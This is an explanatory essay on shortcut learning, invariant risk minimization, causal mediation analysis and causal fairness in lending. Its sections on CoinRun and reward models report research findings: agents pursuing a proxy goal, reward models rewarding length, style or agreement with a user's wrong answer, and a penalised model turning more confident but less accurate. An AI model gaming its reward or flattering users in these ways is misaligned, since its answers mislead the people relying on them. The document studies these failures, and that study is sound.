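Later results were less encouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than ordinary training in any experiment on another set of coloured digits, under two ways of defining the environments. A greyscale model worked perfectly on the same data, so the shapes contained enough information, but IRM had failed to isolate it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes more variants of the original task where the practical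 version of IRM fails, most clearly when colour is stable and shape is not. For text, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM added little to ordinary training and its performance depended on the sample size and on how common and strong the cue was.

Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now writes that the evidence for its superiority "was limited". He blames difficult optimisation and the small amount of information in a label, which leaves many possible rules open. There is also no general recipe for choosing environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a spurious feature looks invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors. It also notes that benchmark studies find model selection and tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. These problems do not refute the invariance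 principle, but they make training with IRM weak evidence that a model has dropped its spurious cues, so someone still has to test the model where the correlation differs.

### When several kinds of invariance conflict

Binkyte and colleagues argue that several goals of trustworthy AI are demands for stability under different changes. Fairness requires predictions that do not change with the protected attribute, robustness requires stability across environments, and privacy requires that adding or removing one person's data makes little difference. Accuracy, by contrast, favours using any correlation that helps. In their view, the goals conflict mainly because developers impose each demand on every correlation at once, instead of using a causal graph to identify which paths to block.

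They illustrate this with simulated data on 6,000 patients, based on their example of age, laboratory results and insurance type. The simulation adds three hospitals whose policies affect readmission, and an imaging artefact that differs between hospitals but does not affect readmission. To measure robustness, they trained each method on data from the first two hospitals and tested it on data from the third.

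| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses age, laboratory results, insurance and the artefact | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | Adds random noise to every feature | Loses accuracy, and an attacker can still infer insurance type |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age and penalises different average predictions for the age groups | Strong fairness, but loses accuracy and relies more on the artefact |
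| Partial causal knowledge | Trains across many hospitals, with insurance types resampled as if patients belonged to the other age group | Best on robustness |
| Full causal graph | Uses only laboratory results and hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge most of the ways in which their comparison favours the causal methods. They measure explainability as the share of the variation in predictions that comes from the features they consider legitimate, so a model with only those features automatically gets a perfect score. That model is also the only one that receives the hospital as an input, and the partial method trains on four extra simulated hospitals. All the results come from one set of equations with a known graph, so the simulation illustrates their argument but hardly tests it. The fairness penalty's failure is still instructive,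 because suppressing one feature moved the model's reliance to another.

### Agents that ran past the coin

A well-known case of shortcut learning comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does. In CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts each level at the far left and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right, past obstacles. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level therefore earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish between them.

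*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separated the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin to random places after training. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Counting coins alone would have hidden much of this, because an agent running to the end often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The 2021 study made a similar comparison by counting how often its agents would have touched an invisible coin. They missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin seems to have influenced them slightly.

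More varied training levels reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agents then collected coins anywhere in the level. They needed no special training objective, because running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

### Reward models that score length and style

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons to score responses. People tend to prefer better answers, but these may also be longer, more confident or more neatly formatted, so a reward model can learn to score those features instead of quality.

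Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models by changing one feature at a time. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and with a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). All five models showed a length bias, but in different directions. The oldest gave long answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, gave them lower scores and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

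When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also tested the effect of a user suggesting a wrong answer, using only questions that each model got right without the suggestion. The models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Rewards also correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

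A model can be right to rely on style, because readers may value it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compared reward models' preferences with people's on pairs of responses that differed in one feature. The mismatch was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structure, such as lists, which people also tend to like.

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, breaks the correlation between style and quality. In its Hard setting, as *BiasReducer* (2026) explains, the better response has less elaborate styling than the worse one. In its Easy setting the better response has more. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

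| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Debiased by the paper's method | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% |
| Corrected for length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

The model corrected only for length scores best in the Hard setting but does worse than guessing in the Easy one, probably because it now favors short answers instead of long ones. A good score where the cue misleads is therefore convincing only if the model also scores well where the cue helps.

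Correcting for one cue can also push a language model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words). But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty seems responsible.

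They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another feature or overcorrecting it, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. Training against the corrected reward leads the language model to produce new responses, which may be unlike those in the set. To tell these outcomes apart, an evaluator has to train a language model against the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select among its responses, and then measure the other features of the result. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough such evidence, and even that would cover only the features that someone thought to measure.

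### Why a genuine mediator passes

Neighbourhood disadvantage passes every test that shopping habits fail. It affects default, the full-records model's reliance on it matches that effect, and its weight alongside savings is the same in both cities. If the lender tested that model on borrowers whose neighbourhoods did not predict default, accuracy would fall, but only because the test had masked the effect of a real cause.

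The same is true of insurance type, which has an identical effect on readmission in all three simulated hospitals. Binkyte and colleagues could not have justified excluding it by comparing those hospitals, and they excluded it for fairness.

In the lending example, the invariance test removes the protected attribute, group, as an unstable predictor because the gap in risk between the groups is 8 points in one city and 5 in the other. The test keeps the main mediator, neighbourhood, which is a stable predictor and accounts for most of the gap in both cities.

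## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a mediator

Multiplying coefficients split the 8-point gap in default risk into 6 points through neighbourhood and 2 through savings, but this method works only in a linear system. If neighbourhood disadvantage harmed one group more than the other, there would be no single coefficient to multiply.

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) define direct and indirect effects without assuming linearity. Pearl uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug is the treatment (A), aspirin is the mediator (M) and recovery is the outcome (Y).

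### Total, controlled and natural effects

The *total effect* is the change in the average outcome when everyone gets the treatment instead of no one. Patients in this comparison take as much aspirin as they like, so the total effect is the relevant figure for deciding whether to offer the drug.

The *controlled direct effect* is the same comparison with everyone's aspirin fixed at one chosen dose. Doctors who want to know whether to encourage aspirin during treatment can compare this effect at different doses.

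The *natural direct effect* also compares treatment with no treatment, but each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would take without the drug. A manufacturer needs this figure to predict whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Patients would still take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts, so fixing one dose for everyone would give the wrong answer.

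The *natural indirect effect* is the change in recovery when nobody gets the drug but each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. This change must come from the difference in aspirin.

Y(a) and M(a) are the outcome and mediator value a person would have under do(A = a). Y(a, m) is the outcome they would have under do(A = a, M = m), and E is the average over the population.

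| Effect | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] |
| Controlled direct, at M = m | E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] |

Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a person who receives the treatment but has the mediator value they would have had without it. Robins and Greenland called the natural direct effect the "pure" direct effect before Pearl renamed it.

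Holding aspirin fixed blocks the path through aspirin, but holding variables fixed cannot block the direct arrow from the drug to recovery, so there is no controlled indirect effect. Miles (2022) explains in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give an indirect effect either. Suppose half the patients take aspirin whether or not they get the drug, and the drug cures people only if they also take aspirin. The drug then cures half the patients, but would cure none if nobody took aspirin. Subtracting the controlled direct effect of zero from the total effect of a half leaves a half, even though the drug does not affect whether anyone takes aspirin.

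### The lending example, path by path

In the lending example, the treatment is group membership. Using the average values of neighbourhood (Z) and savings (S), the default risk is

- 30 + 3 × 0 − 2 × 8 = 14 in group 0
- 30 + 3 × 2 − 2 × 7 = 22 in group 1
- 30 + 3 × 2 − 2 × 8 = 20 if only neighbourhood changes to its group 1 value
- 30 + 3 × 0 − 2 × 7 = 16 if only savings change to their group 1 value

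The total effect is therefore 8 points, with 6 passing through neighbourhood and 2 through savings. There is no direct effect, because the example has no arrow straight from group to default. But "direct" is always relative to the chosen mediator, so a researcher who studied only neighbourhood would report a direct effect of 2 points, all of which passes through savings.

The same definitions apply to a lender's scores, with the model's formula in place of the equation for default.

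| Effect of group | On default risk | On score, full records | On score, no addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through neighbourhood | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Through savings | 2 | 2 | 2.86 |
| Through shopping habits | 0 | 0 | 2.57 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 5.43 |

Neighbourhood mediates most of the effect on default but none of the effect on the second lender's scores.

### When paths share a variable

Suppose that living in a disadvantaged area also makes it harder to save, so that each point of Z lowers S by half a point. Three paths now lead from group to default:

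- A → Z → Y carries 2 × 3 = 6 points
- A → S → Y carries −1 × −2 = 2 points
- A → Z → S → Y carries 2 × −0.5 × −2 = 2 points

The total effect is 10 points. Paths through neighbourhood carry 8 points and paths through savings carry 4. These add up to 12 because the last path runs through both mediators and is counted twice. Separating the paths requires measuring a *path-specific effect*, the part of an effect carried by a chosen set of causal paths.

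Pearl's method is to let a variable pass on its changed value along some arrows and its original value along others. For the path A → Z → S → Y, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The equation for neighbourhood receives A = 1, so average disadvantage rises from 0 to 2.
2. The equation for savings receives the new neighbourhood value but the old A = 0, so average savings fall from 8 to 7.
3. The equation for default receives the new savings but the old neighbourhood value, so average risk rises from 14 to 16.

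The effect is 2 points, as expected. Setting variables from outside could not produce this situation, because neighbourhood has to be 2 in one equation and 0 in another.

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) apply the method to college admissions. In their graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both a student's preparation for college and their score on an admissions test. Preparation also affects the score, and the admissions committee sees only race and the score. To isolate the path from race through opportunities and the test score to the decision, they calculate a new score from the changed opportunities and the original preparation, then calculate the decision from the new score and the original race. The result captures things like access to test coaching but leaves out any effect of better preparation.

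### Why the parts need not add up

Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only if given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. In symbols, M = A and Y = A × M. If given the drug, the patient takes aspirin and recovers, so the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug.

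The missing 1 comes from the combination of the two. VanderWeele (2014), in *A Unification of Mediation and Interaction*, divides a total effect into four parts, one of which is due to mediation and interaction together. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes this part as

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0))

For Pearl's patient, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the other three parts are zero if the reference level is no aspirin.

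The indirect effect also depends on the starting value of A. Taking the aspirin away from a *treated* patient removes the whole benefit, so the indirect effect measured from A = 1 is 1. Many authors, including Miles, define the natural indirect effect this way, as E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]. This effect and the natural direct effect measured from A = 0 always add up to the total effect, but only because the definition assigns the whole interaction to the indirect part.

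In the original lending example, the two definitions agree. Now suppose that a point of neighbourhood disadvantage adds 3 points of risk in group 0 but 4 points in group 1, and that neighbourhood no longer affects savings. The total effect is then 10 points. Starting from group 0, 6 of them pass through neighbourhood, 2 pass through savings, and 2 come from the interaction. Under the other definition, 8 pass through neighbourhood. The share of the effect that passes through neighbourhood can therefore be correctly reported as 60% or 80%, so the percentage means little without its definition.

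Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which the direct path harms half the people and the indirect path benefits them by the same amount, while the reverse holds for the other half. The treatment leaves nobody worse off overall, even though each path harms half the population.

### Estimating the effects from data

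Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) for an actual person, so researchers have to infer its average. Under the right conditions, they can use the *mediation formula*:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0)

The formula takes the average outcome among treated people at each value of the mediator and weights it by how common that value is among untreated people. In the original lending example, members of group 1 with neighbourhood disadvantage z have an average risk of 16 + 3z. Disadvantage averages 0 in group 0, so the formula gives 16. Group 0's average risk is 14, and the 2-point difference matches the effect through savings.

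The formula relies on several conditions:

- The treatment and the outcome have no hidden common cause.
- The treatment and the mediator have no hidden common cause.
- The mediator and the outcome have no hidden common cause.
- The treatment does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome, even a recorded one.
- Every relevant value of the mediator occurs both with and without the treatment.

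A fully segregated city would violate the last condition, because the data would contain no members of group 1 in group 0's neighbourhoods.

Randomly assigning the treatment rules out hidden causes of the treatment, but not of the mediator. Patients who take aspirin may differ in other ways that affect recovery. Randomly assigning the aspirin as well would solve that problem but remove the drug's influence on who takes aspirin, which is part of what the researchers want to measure. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in random order, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

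The condition that the treatment must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome is often the hardest to meet. If neighbourhood affects savings, as in the three-path example, then group affects a common cause of savings and default. The natural direct effect that bypasses savings depends on whether each person would default with the savings they would have in group 0 and everything else as it would be in group 1. That outcome involves two neighbourhoods for the same person, because their group 0 neighbourhood shapes their savings and their group 1 neighbourhood affects default, but the data contain only one of them.

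Andrews and Didelez (2020) show in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that this does not matter in a linear model, because changing group shifts everyone's neighbourhood by the same amount. Without linearity, other assumptions can take its place. Robins and Richardson (2010) consider two in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. One is that a person's values with and without the treatment are unrelated, and the other is that everyone keeps the same rank in both cases. These assumptions lead to different formulas, and the data cannot be used to choose between them, so Robins and Richardson advise against adopting them merely to get an answer.

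This is a serious problem for research on race and poverty. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* notes that studies of health inequality rarely meet the condition, because socio-economic circumstances affect almost every part of life, including most of the factors that influence both the mediator and the outcome.

### The objection that natural effects combine two worlds

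Even when the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and the outcome, the mediation formula needs a further assumption. The outcome a person would have with the treatment, at any fixed value of the mediator, must be independent of the mediator value that person would have without the treatment. This assumption is called *cross-world independence* because the two quantities belong to situations that cannot both happen to the same person. To observe both, an experimenter would have to observe someone untreated, return them to their original state, and then treat them. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states that the observed data carry no information about how the two quantities are related.

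Pearl's models imply cross-world independence when every variable has its own independent noise. Robins and Richardson point out that a weaker kind of causal model makes all the same predictions about experiments on the treatment and the mediator without implying this independence. So no experiment on those variables could show that an estimate of a natural effect was wrong.

Andrews and Didelez illustrate how the assumption could fail with an imagined study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by helping people walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows walking in people who have not had the operation. In people who have had it, the gene does not affect walking but causes worse scarring, which lowers quality of life. Walking speed and quality of life therefore have no common cause within either group. But people who would walk slowly without surgery are more likely to have the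 gene, and so to scar badly after surgery, and the mediation formula does not account for this connection.

They simulated the example with 327,680 combinations of settings that they considered plausible. When quality of life had only two values, good or poor, the formula's error never exceeded about 0.04 in probability. That error could still be large relative to the effect. In the worst case, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. Without the assumption of cross-world independence, the same data were compatible with any value from −0.42 to 0.57. The gene is invented, so this is not evidence that real studies make such errors, but it shows how much of an estimate's precision can come from an untestable assumption.

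Mediation analysis of a neural network avoids this difficulty because researchers can run the same network on the same input under both conditions, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

### Replacing the natural effects

Pearl defends natural effects with the example of a nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. The risk for people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes is then E[Y(1, M(0))], since they smoke but have the blood pressure of non-smokers. A trial could measure this risk directly.

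Robins and Richardson reply that the example brings in new variables. It divides smoking into nicotine and everything else, and the trial sets each part separately in a single world. Effects defined this way are called *separable effects*. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses them to separate the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia. The lending example would require dividing group membership into parts that act on different mediators. For instance, discrimination by landlords might affect only where people live, and discrimination by employers only what they can save. A city could reduce either kind of discrimination, so the effect of each would have a clear meaning, but whether the two act this separately is a factual question.

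*Interventional effects* change the mediator instead. Each person receives a value drawn at random from the values that similar people would have under a given treatment, and not their own value. If G(a) is such a random draw under treatment a, the effects are

- direct: E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]
- indirect: E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

In the lending example, the indirect effect compares group 1's outcomes under two random draws of neighbourhoods, one from those where its own members live and one from those where group 0 lives. Researchers can estimate direct and indirect effects defined this way without assuming cross-world independence, even when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, provided they have recorded that common cause. However, the two effects may not add up to the ordinary total effect.

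Miles's more basic objection is that an interventional indirect effect can exist when no individual has an indirect effect. Suppose the treatment changes the mediator from 0 to 1 for half the population, but the mediator does not affect their outcome. For the other half, the mediator determines the outcome, but the treatment does not change the mediator. If nothing recorded before the treatment distinguishes the halves, a randomly drawn mediator value is 50 percentage points more likely to be 1 under treatment than without it. The draw affects the outcome for half the population, so the interventional indirect effect is 25 percentage points, even though the treatment changes nobody's outcome through the mediator.

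Defenders of interventional effects consider such cases extremely unusual. Miles replies that ruling them out requires a further assumption, and that even then the effect could have the wrong sign. Interventional effects therefore seem better suited to predicting the result of a policy, such as allocating housing without regard to group, than to establishing how a treatment affects individuals.

Interventional effects still require good records. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?* uses them because cross-world independence is not credible for its Korean patients. The severity of their disease probably affects both pain and spending, but the survey did not measure it. The study acknowledges that using these effects gives the question a clear meaning but does not correct for unmeasured severity.

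### How adjusting for a mediator can mislead

A common shortcut is to compare people with the same value of the mediator and treat any remaining difference as the direct effect. This can hide a real effect. In the original lending example, borrowers with the same neighbourhood disadvantage and savings have the same expected risk in both groups. An analyst who adjusted for both variables would find that group made no difference, although its total effect is 8 points. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* describes the same danger in medicine, where adjusting for income or education can remove part of the effect of race researchers set out to measure. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) therefore recommends that researchers estimating a total effect generally adjust for confounders but not for mediators.

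Adjusting for a mediator can also create an effect that does not exist. Suppose the lender has no record of family wealth (W), which is unrelated to group but helps people live in better neighbourhoods and repay their loans. Leaving out savings and all other noise, the equations might be

- Z = 2A − W
- Y = 14 + 3Z − W

Group affects default only through neighbourhood, by 2 × 3 = 6 points, so the direct effect is zero. But the first equation gives W = 2A − Z, and substituting this into the second gives Y = 14 + 4Z − 2A. Among people in the same neighbourhood, members of group 1 appear 2 points safer than members of group 0, because those who reached that neighbourhood despite their group's disadvantage have wealthier families. The analyst would report a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of 8. These add up to the correct total of 6, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

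Recording family wealth would solve the problem here, unless group also affected family wealth. Adjusting for wealth would then block part of the effect of group, while not adjusting would leave the relationship between neighbourhood and default confounded.

### Size and legitimacy

Even a perfect estimate of an indirect effect does not settle whether a decision-maker may act on the mediator. In the less segregated city, 3 points of risk pass through neighbourhood instead of 6, but that does not make an objection to penalising people for segregation half as strong. The admissions committee that Nilforoshan and colleagues describe might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation for college and reject the effect that reaches the test score by other routes, and it could do so before anyone had measured either effect.

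## Whether a lending decision may use zip code

The argument for letting a lender act on neighbourhood, usually recorded as a zip code, has three premises:

- Zip code predicts default.
- It does so partly because living in a disadvantaged area causes default.
- Lenders may price real risk, or refuse it.

The argument against also has three:

- Segregation produced the link between group and neighbourhood.
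- Applicants did not choose that link.
- A lender that uses zip code passes the effects of past discrimination on to them.

All six could be true at once, so neither side can win just by proving its facts.

### Testing the premises

That zip code predicts default is the easiest premise to check, but it supports very little. Shopping habits also predict default, without causing it.

Causation is a better reason to use zip code, but it only justifies a weight that matches the true effect. In the lending example, a lender that recorded only neighbourhood would add 3.5 points to the score for each point of disadvantage, although the true effect is 3. A lender that defends zip code as a cause of default therefore has to show that its weight matches the effect, which is harder than showing that an effect exists. The actual causes are things like scarce jobs and expensive credit, and a lender that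 could measure these for each applicant would have less need for the zip code.

Researchers disagree about where zip code belongs in the causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, list it among the confounders, which in their scheme are variables that the protected attribute does not influence. In the lending example, neighbourhood is a mediator instead. According to Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), how to draw the relationship between age, race and neighbourhood depends partly on judgements about which influences are fair.

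The premise that lenders may price real risk is a moral one. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a business owner who is more likely to default because the local community is prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. The risk is real, and a loan that ignores it could leave the owner struggling with debt. But Silva points out that this reasoning assumes the applicant must bear most of the cost of failure. Someone has to bear that cost, but public or charitable funds could cover some of it, or tax incentives could encourage banks to do so.

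Segregation, however, explains only part of what zip code measures. In the lending example, where Z = 2A + noise, half of the variance in neighbourhood disadvantage comes from group and the other half from differences between members of the same group. The objection based on segregation therefore supports removing the part of neighbourhood disadvantage that comes from group, but not necessarily the whole variable.

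The premise about choice, taken alone, would also rule out using savings. Group lowers savings by one point in the example, and applicants did not choose that either, but few people would want lenders to ignore savings. The premise is more plausible when combined with the claim about past discrimination, since being held responsible for a wrong one has suffered seems worse than merely being unlucky.

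That claim is true of the full-records model in the sense that 6 points of the gap in its scores pass through neighbourhood. Deleting addresses would still leave a gap of 5.4 points. People still dispute whether a lender's interest in accuracy justifies passing the effect on.

### The sceptic and the benevolent view

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two standpoints on this question. The *sceptic* objects to every causal path from the protected attribute to the model's output unless a *resolving variable* blocks it. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way someone has judged acceptable. If any path remains unblocked, the model exhibits *unresolved discrimination*. The *benevolent* view allows every path except those through a variable someone has labelled a proxy.

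The standard example of a resolving variable comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). But within departments, it accepted women at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher one. Women had applied more often than men to departments with many applicants per place.

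Department choice is a mediator here, since sex affects which department people apply to and the department affects their chance of admission. A sceptic who accepts department choice as a resolving variable has no further objection to that path. Someone who thinks women were steered away from less competitive departments might reject it, even with the same admissions figures.

Neighbourhood has the same position in the lending example as department choice has at Berkeley. The verdict on the full-records model depends on the labels:

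| Labels | Sceptic | Benevolent view |
|---|---|---|
| None | Objects to both paths | Allows both paths |
| Savings resolving | Objects to the neighbourhood path | Allows both paths |
| Neighbourhood a proxy | Objects to both paths | Objects to the neighbourhood path |
| Savings and neighbourhood resolving | Allows both paths | Allows both paths |

The standpoints differ mainly in how they treat variables that nobody has labelled. For the lender without addresses, whose model relies on shopping habits, the sceptic objects to the path through those habits by default, while the benevolent view allows it until someone labels them a proxy. The sceptic's rule is therefore safer for models with many obscure features, but it is hard to apply when a protected attribute can influence almost everything. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues note in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness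 in Observational Health Data* (2026) that most variables in a medical record could be effects of the protected attribute, so a model that excluded them all would have little left to use.

### Identical data from two different worlds

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test using only records of group, features, scores and outcomes can determine in general whether there is unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving. Many fairness tests use only such records. *Demographic parity*, for example, requires scores to be statistically independent of group, and *equalised odds* requires this among people with the same true outcome.

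The proof constructs two worlds in which group (A) is −1 or 1 with equal chance and the outcome (Y) is −1 or 1. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | A → X₁ → Y, with arrows from A and X₁ to X₂ | A → Y → X₂, with arrows from A and X₂ to X₁ |
| Outcome | Y = 1 with probability σ(2X₁) | Y = 1 with probability σ(2A) |
| X₁ | Bell curve around A + 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise around A − 1 | X₁ = A + X₂ |
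| X₂ | X₂ = X₁ − A | X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1 |

In a lending version, Y = 1 means that the borrower repaid. In World 1, X₁ could be income, which depends on group and determines repayment. In World 2, group affects repayment through some unrecorded route, X₂ is a later credit rating that reflects repayment, and X₁ is that rating plus group.

Worlds 1 and 2 produce identical data. In World 2, X₁ equals A + Y + noise, and Y is 1 with probability σ(2A), which gives the same mixture of bell curves as in World 1. A contributes 2A to the log-odds that Y = 1, and X₂ contributes 2X₂. These sum to 2X₁, so the probability of repayment is σ(2X₁), also as in World 1.

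The best score is therefore X₁ in both worlds. Suppose X₁ is a resolving variable. In World 1, group affects the score only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In World 2, the best predictor combines A with X₂, and group reaches it directly and through repayment, without passing through X₁. The same scores on the same data are acceptable to the sceptic in one world and not in the other. (The World 2 verdict also depends on drawing the score as a function of A and X₂. If a program read their sum from a column labelled X₁, the resolving variable would technically block every path.)

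The theorem relies on a numerical coincidence in World 1, where X₂ is independent of group among people with the same outcome only because the equations balance exactly. In World 2, the same independence follows from the shape of the graph. An auditor who assumes such coincidences do not occur can learn more from data, although Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cases arise naturally when people design predictors. Outside knowledge can also help. If the lender recorded X₂ before making the loan, X₂ cannot be an effect of repayment, which rules out World 2.

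### Correcting for a proxy

Someone who takes the benevolent view and calls neighbourhood a proxy wants a score that would stay the same, on average and in its spread, if an intervention changed the neighbourhood. Deleting the proxy achieves this only if it does not affect the other features. Kilbertus and colleagues derive a correction for a linear system where the protected attribute A affects a proxy P and a feature X, and P also affects X:

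- P = cA + noise
- X = dA + bP + noise
- Score = pP + qX

The number b is the effect of the proxy on the feature. Under do(P = p₀), the score becomes

(p + qb)p₀ + q(dA + noise)

The value p₀ has no influence if p + qb = 0, which means p = −qb. Putting this back into the score gives

Score = −qbP + qX = q(X − bP)

The score is therefore proportional to X − bP, the feature minus the proxy's contribution. The lender can choose q to fit its data.

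In the version of the lending example with three paths, unlike the original, each point of neighbourhood disadvantage (Z) lowers savings (S) by half a point. With neighbourhood as the proxy and savings as the feature, b is −0.5 and the corrected feature is S + 0.5Z. An applicant with savings of 6 in an area with Z = 2 then counts the same as one with savings of 7 in an area with Z = 0. The lender could not make this correction if it deleted addresses.

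In this example, the correct value of b is −0.5, the slope of savings on neighbourhood within each group. The straight-line slope across all applicants is −0.75, because group affects both savings and neighbourhood. A lender that used −0.75 would overcorrect, and moving an applicant to a worse area would then increase their corrected savings. To estimate b correctly, the lender needs a record of group.

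Even with the right correction, a lender that chooses q to predict default as well as possible gets −4, although the true effect of savings is −2. Corrected savings are still one point lower in group 1, so they help the score predict the neighbourhood disadvantage that the lender tried to remove. The corrected score differs by 4 points between the groups, which is permissible under the benevolent view because the path from group to savings no longer passes through neighbourhood.

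The sceptic's version of the correction must remove the influence of group itself. Kilbertus and colleagues find that this generally requires giving the model the protected attribute. Otherwise the lender has to drop the affected feature, including any acceptable information in it. In the original lending example, with savings as the only resolving variable, the corrected score is

33 + 3(Z − 2A) − 2S

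This compares each applicant's neighbourhood with the average for their group. The groups' scores still differ by 2 points, and the whole difference comes through savings.

### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

*Counterfactual fairness* asks whether an individual would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Nilforoshan and colleagues write the condition as

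E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

where D is the decision, X is everything the decision-maker observes about the person, including their group, and D(a′) is the decision they would have received with group set to a′.

Take an applicant from group 1 with Z = 3 and S = 7. Their neighbourhood is one point worse than the group's average, and their savings are exactly average. If the same deviations would have occurred in group 0, the applicant would have had Z = 1 and S = 8 there. The full-records model gives scores of 25 and 17 in the two cases, so it is not counterfactually fair. A fair alternative uses only the deviations:

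18 + 3(Z − 2A) − 2(S − 8 + A)

This gives 21 in both cases.

*Path-specific fairness* allows the protected attribute to influence the decision along some paths but not others. Suppose the lender accepts only the path through savings. The test then changes the applicant's group everywhere except in the equation for savings. This applicant would have Z = 1 and S = 7, and the sceptic's corrected score would be 22, the same as before the change.

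Plečko and Bareinboim argue in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that a protected attribute's influence on a prediction along an accepted path should equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path. The lender without addresses fails this test even if everyone accepts savings as a basis for lending, because savings carry 2.86 points of the gap in its scores but only 2 points of the gap in risk. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) show in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* that a predictor meeting the demands on every path may not exist. Their method then lets the user trade one demand against another.

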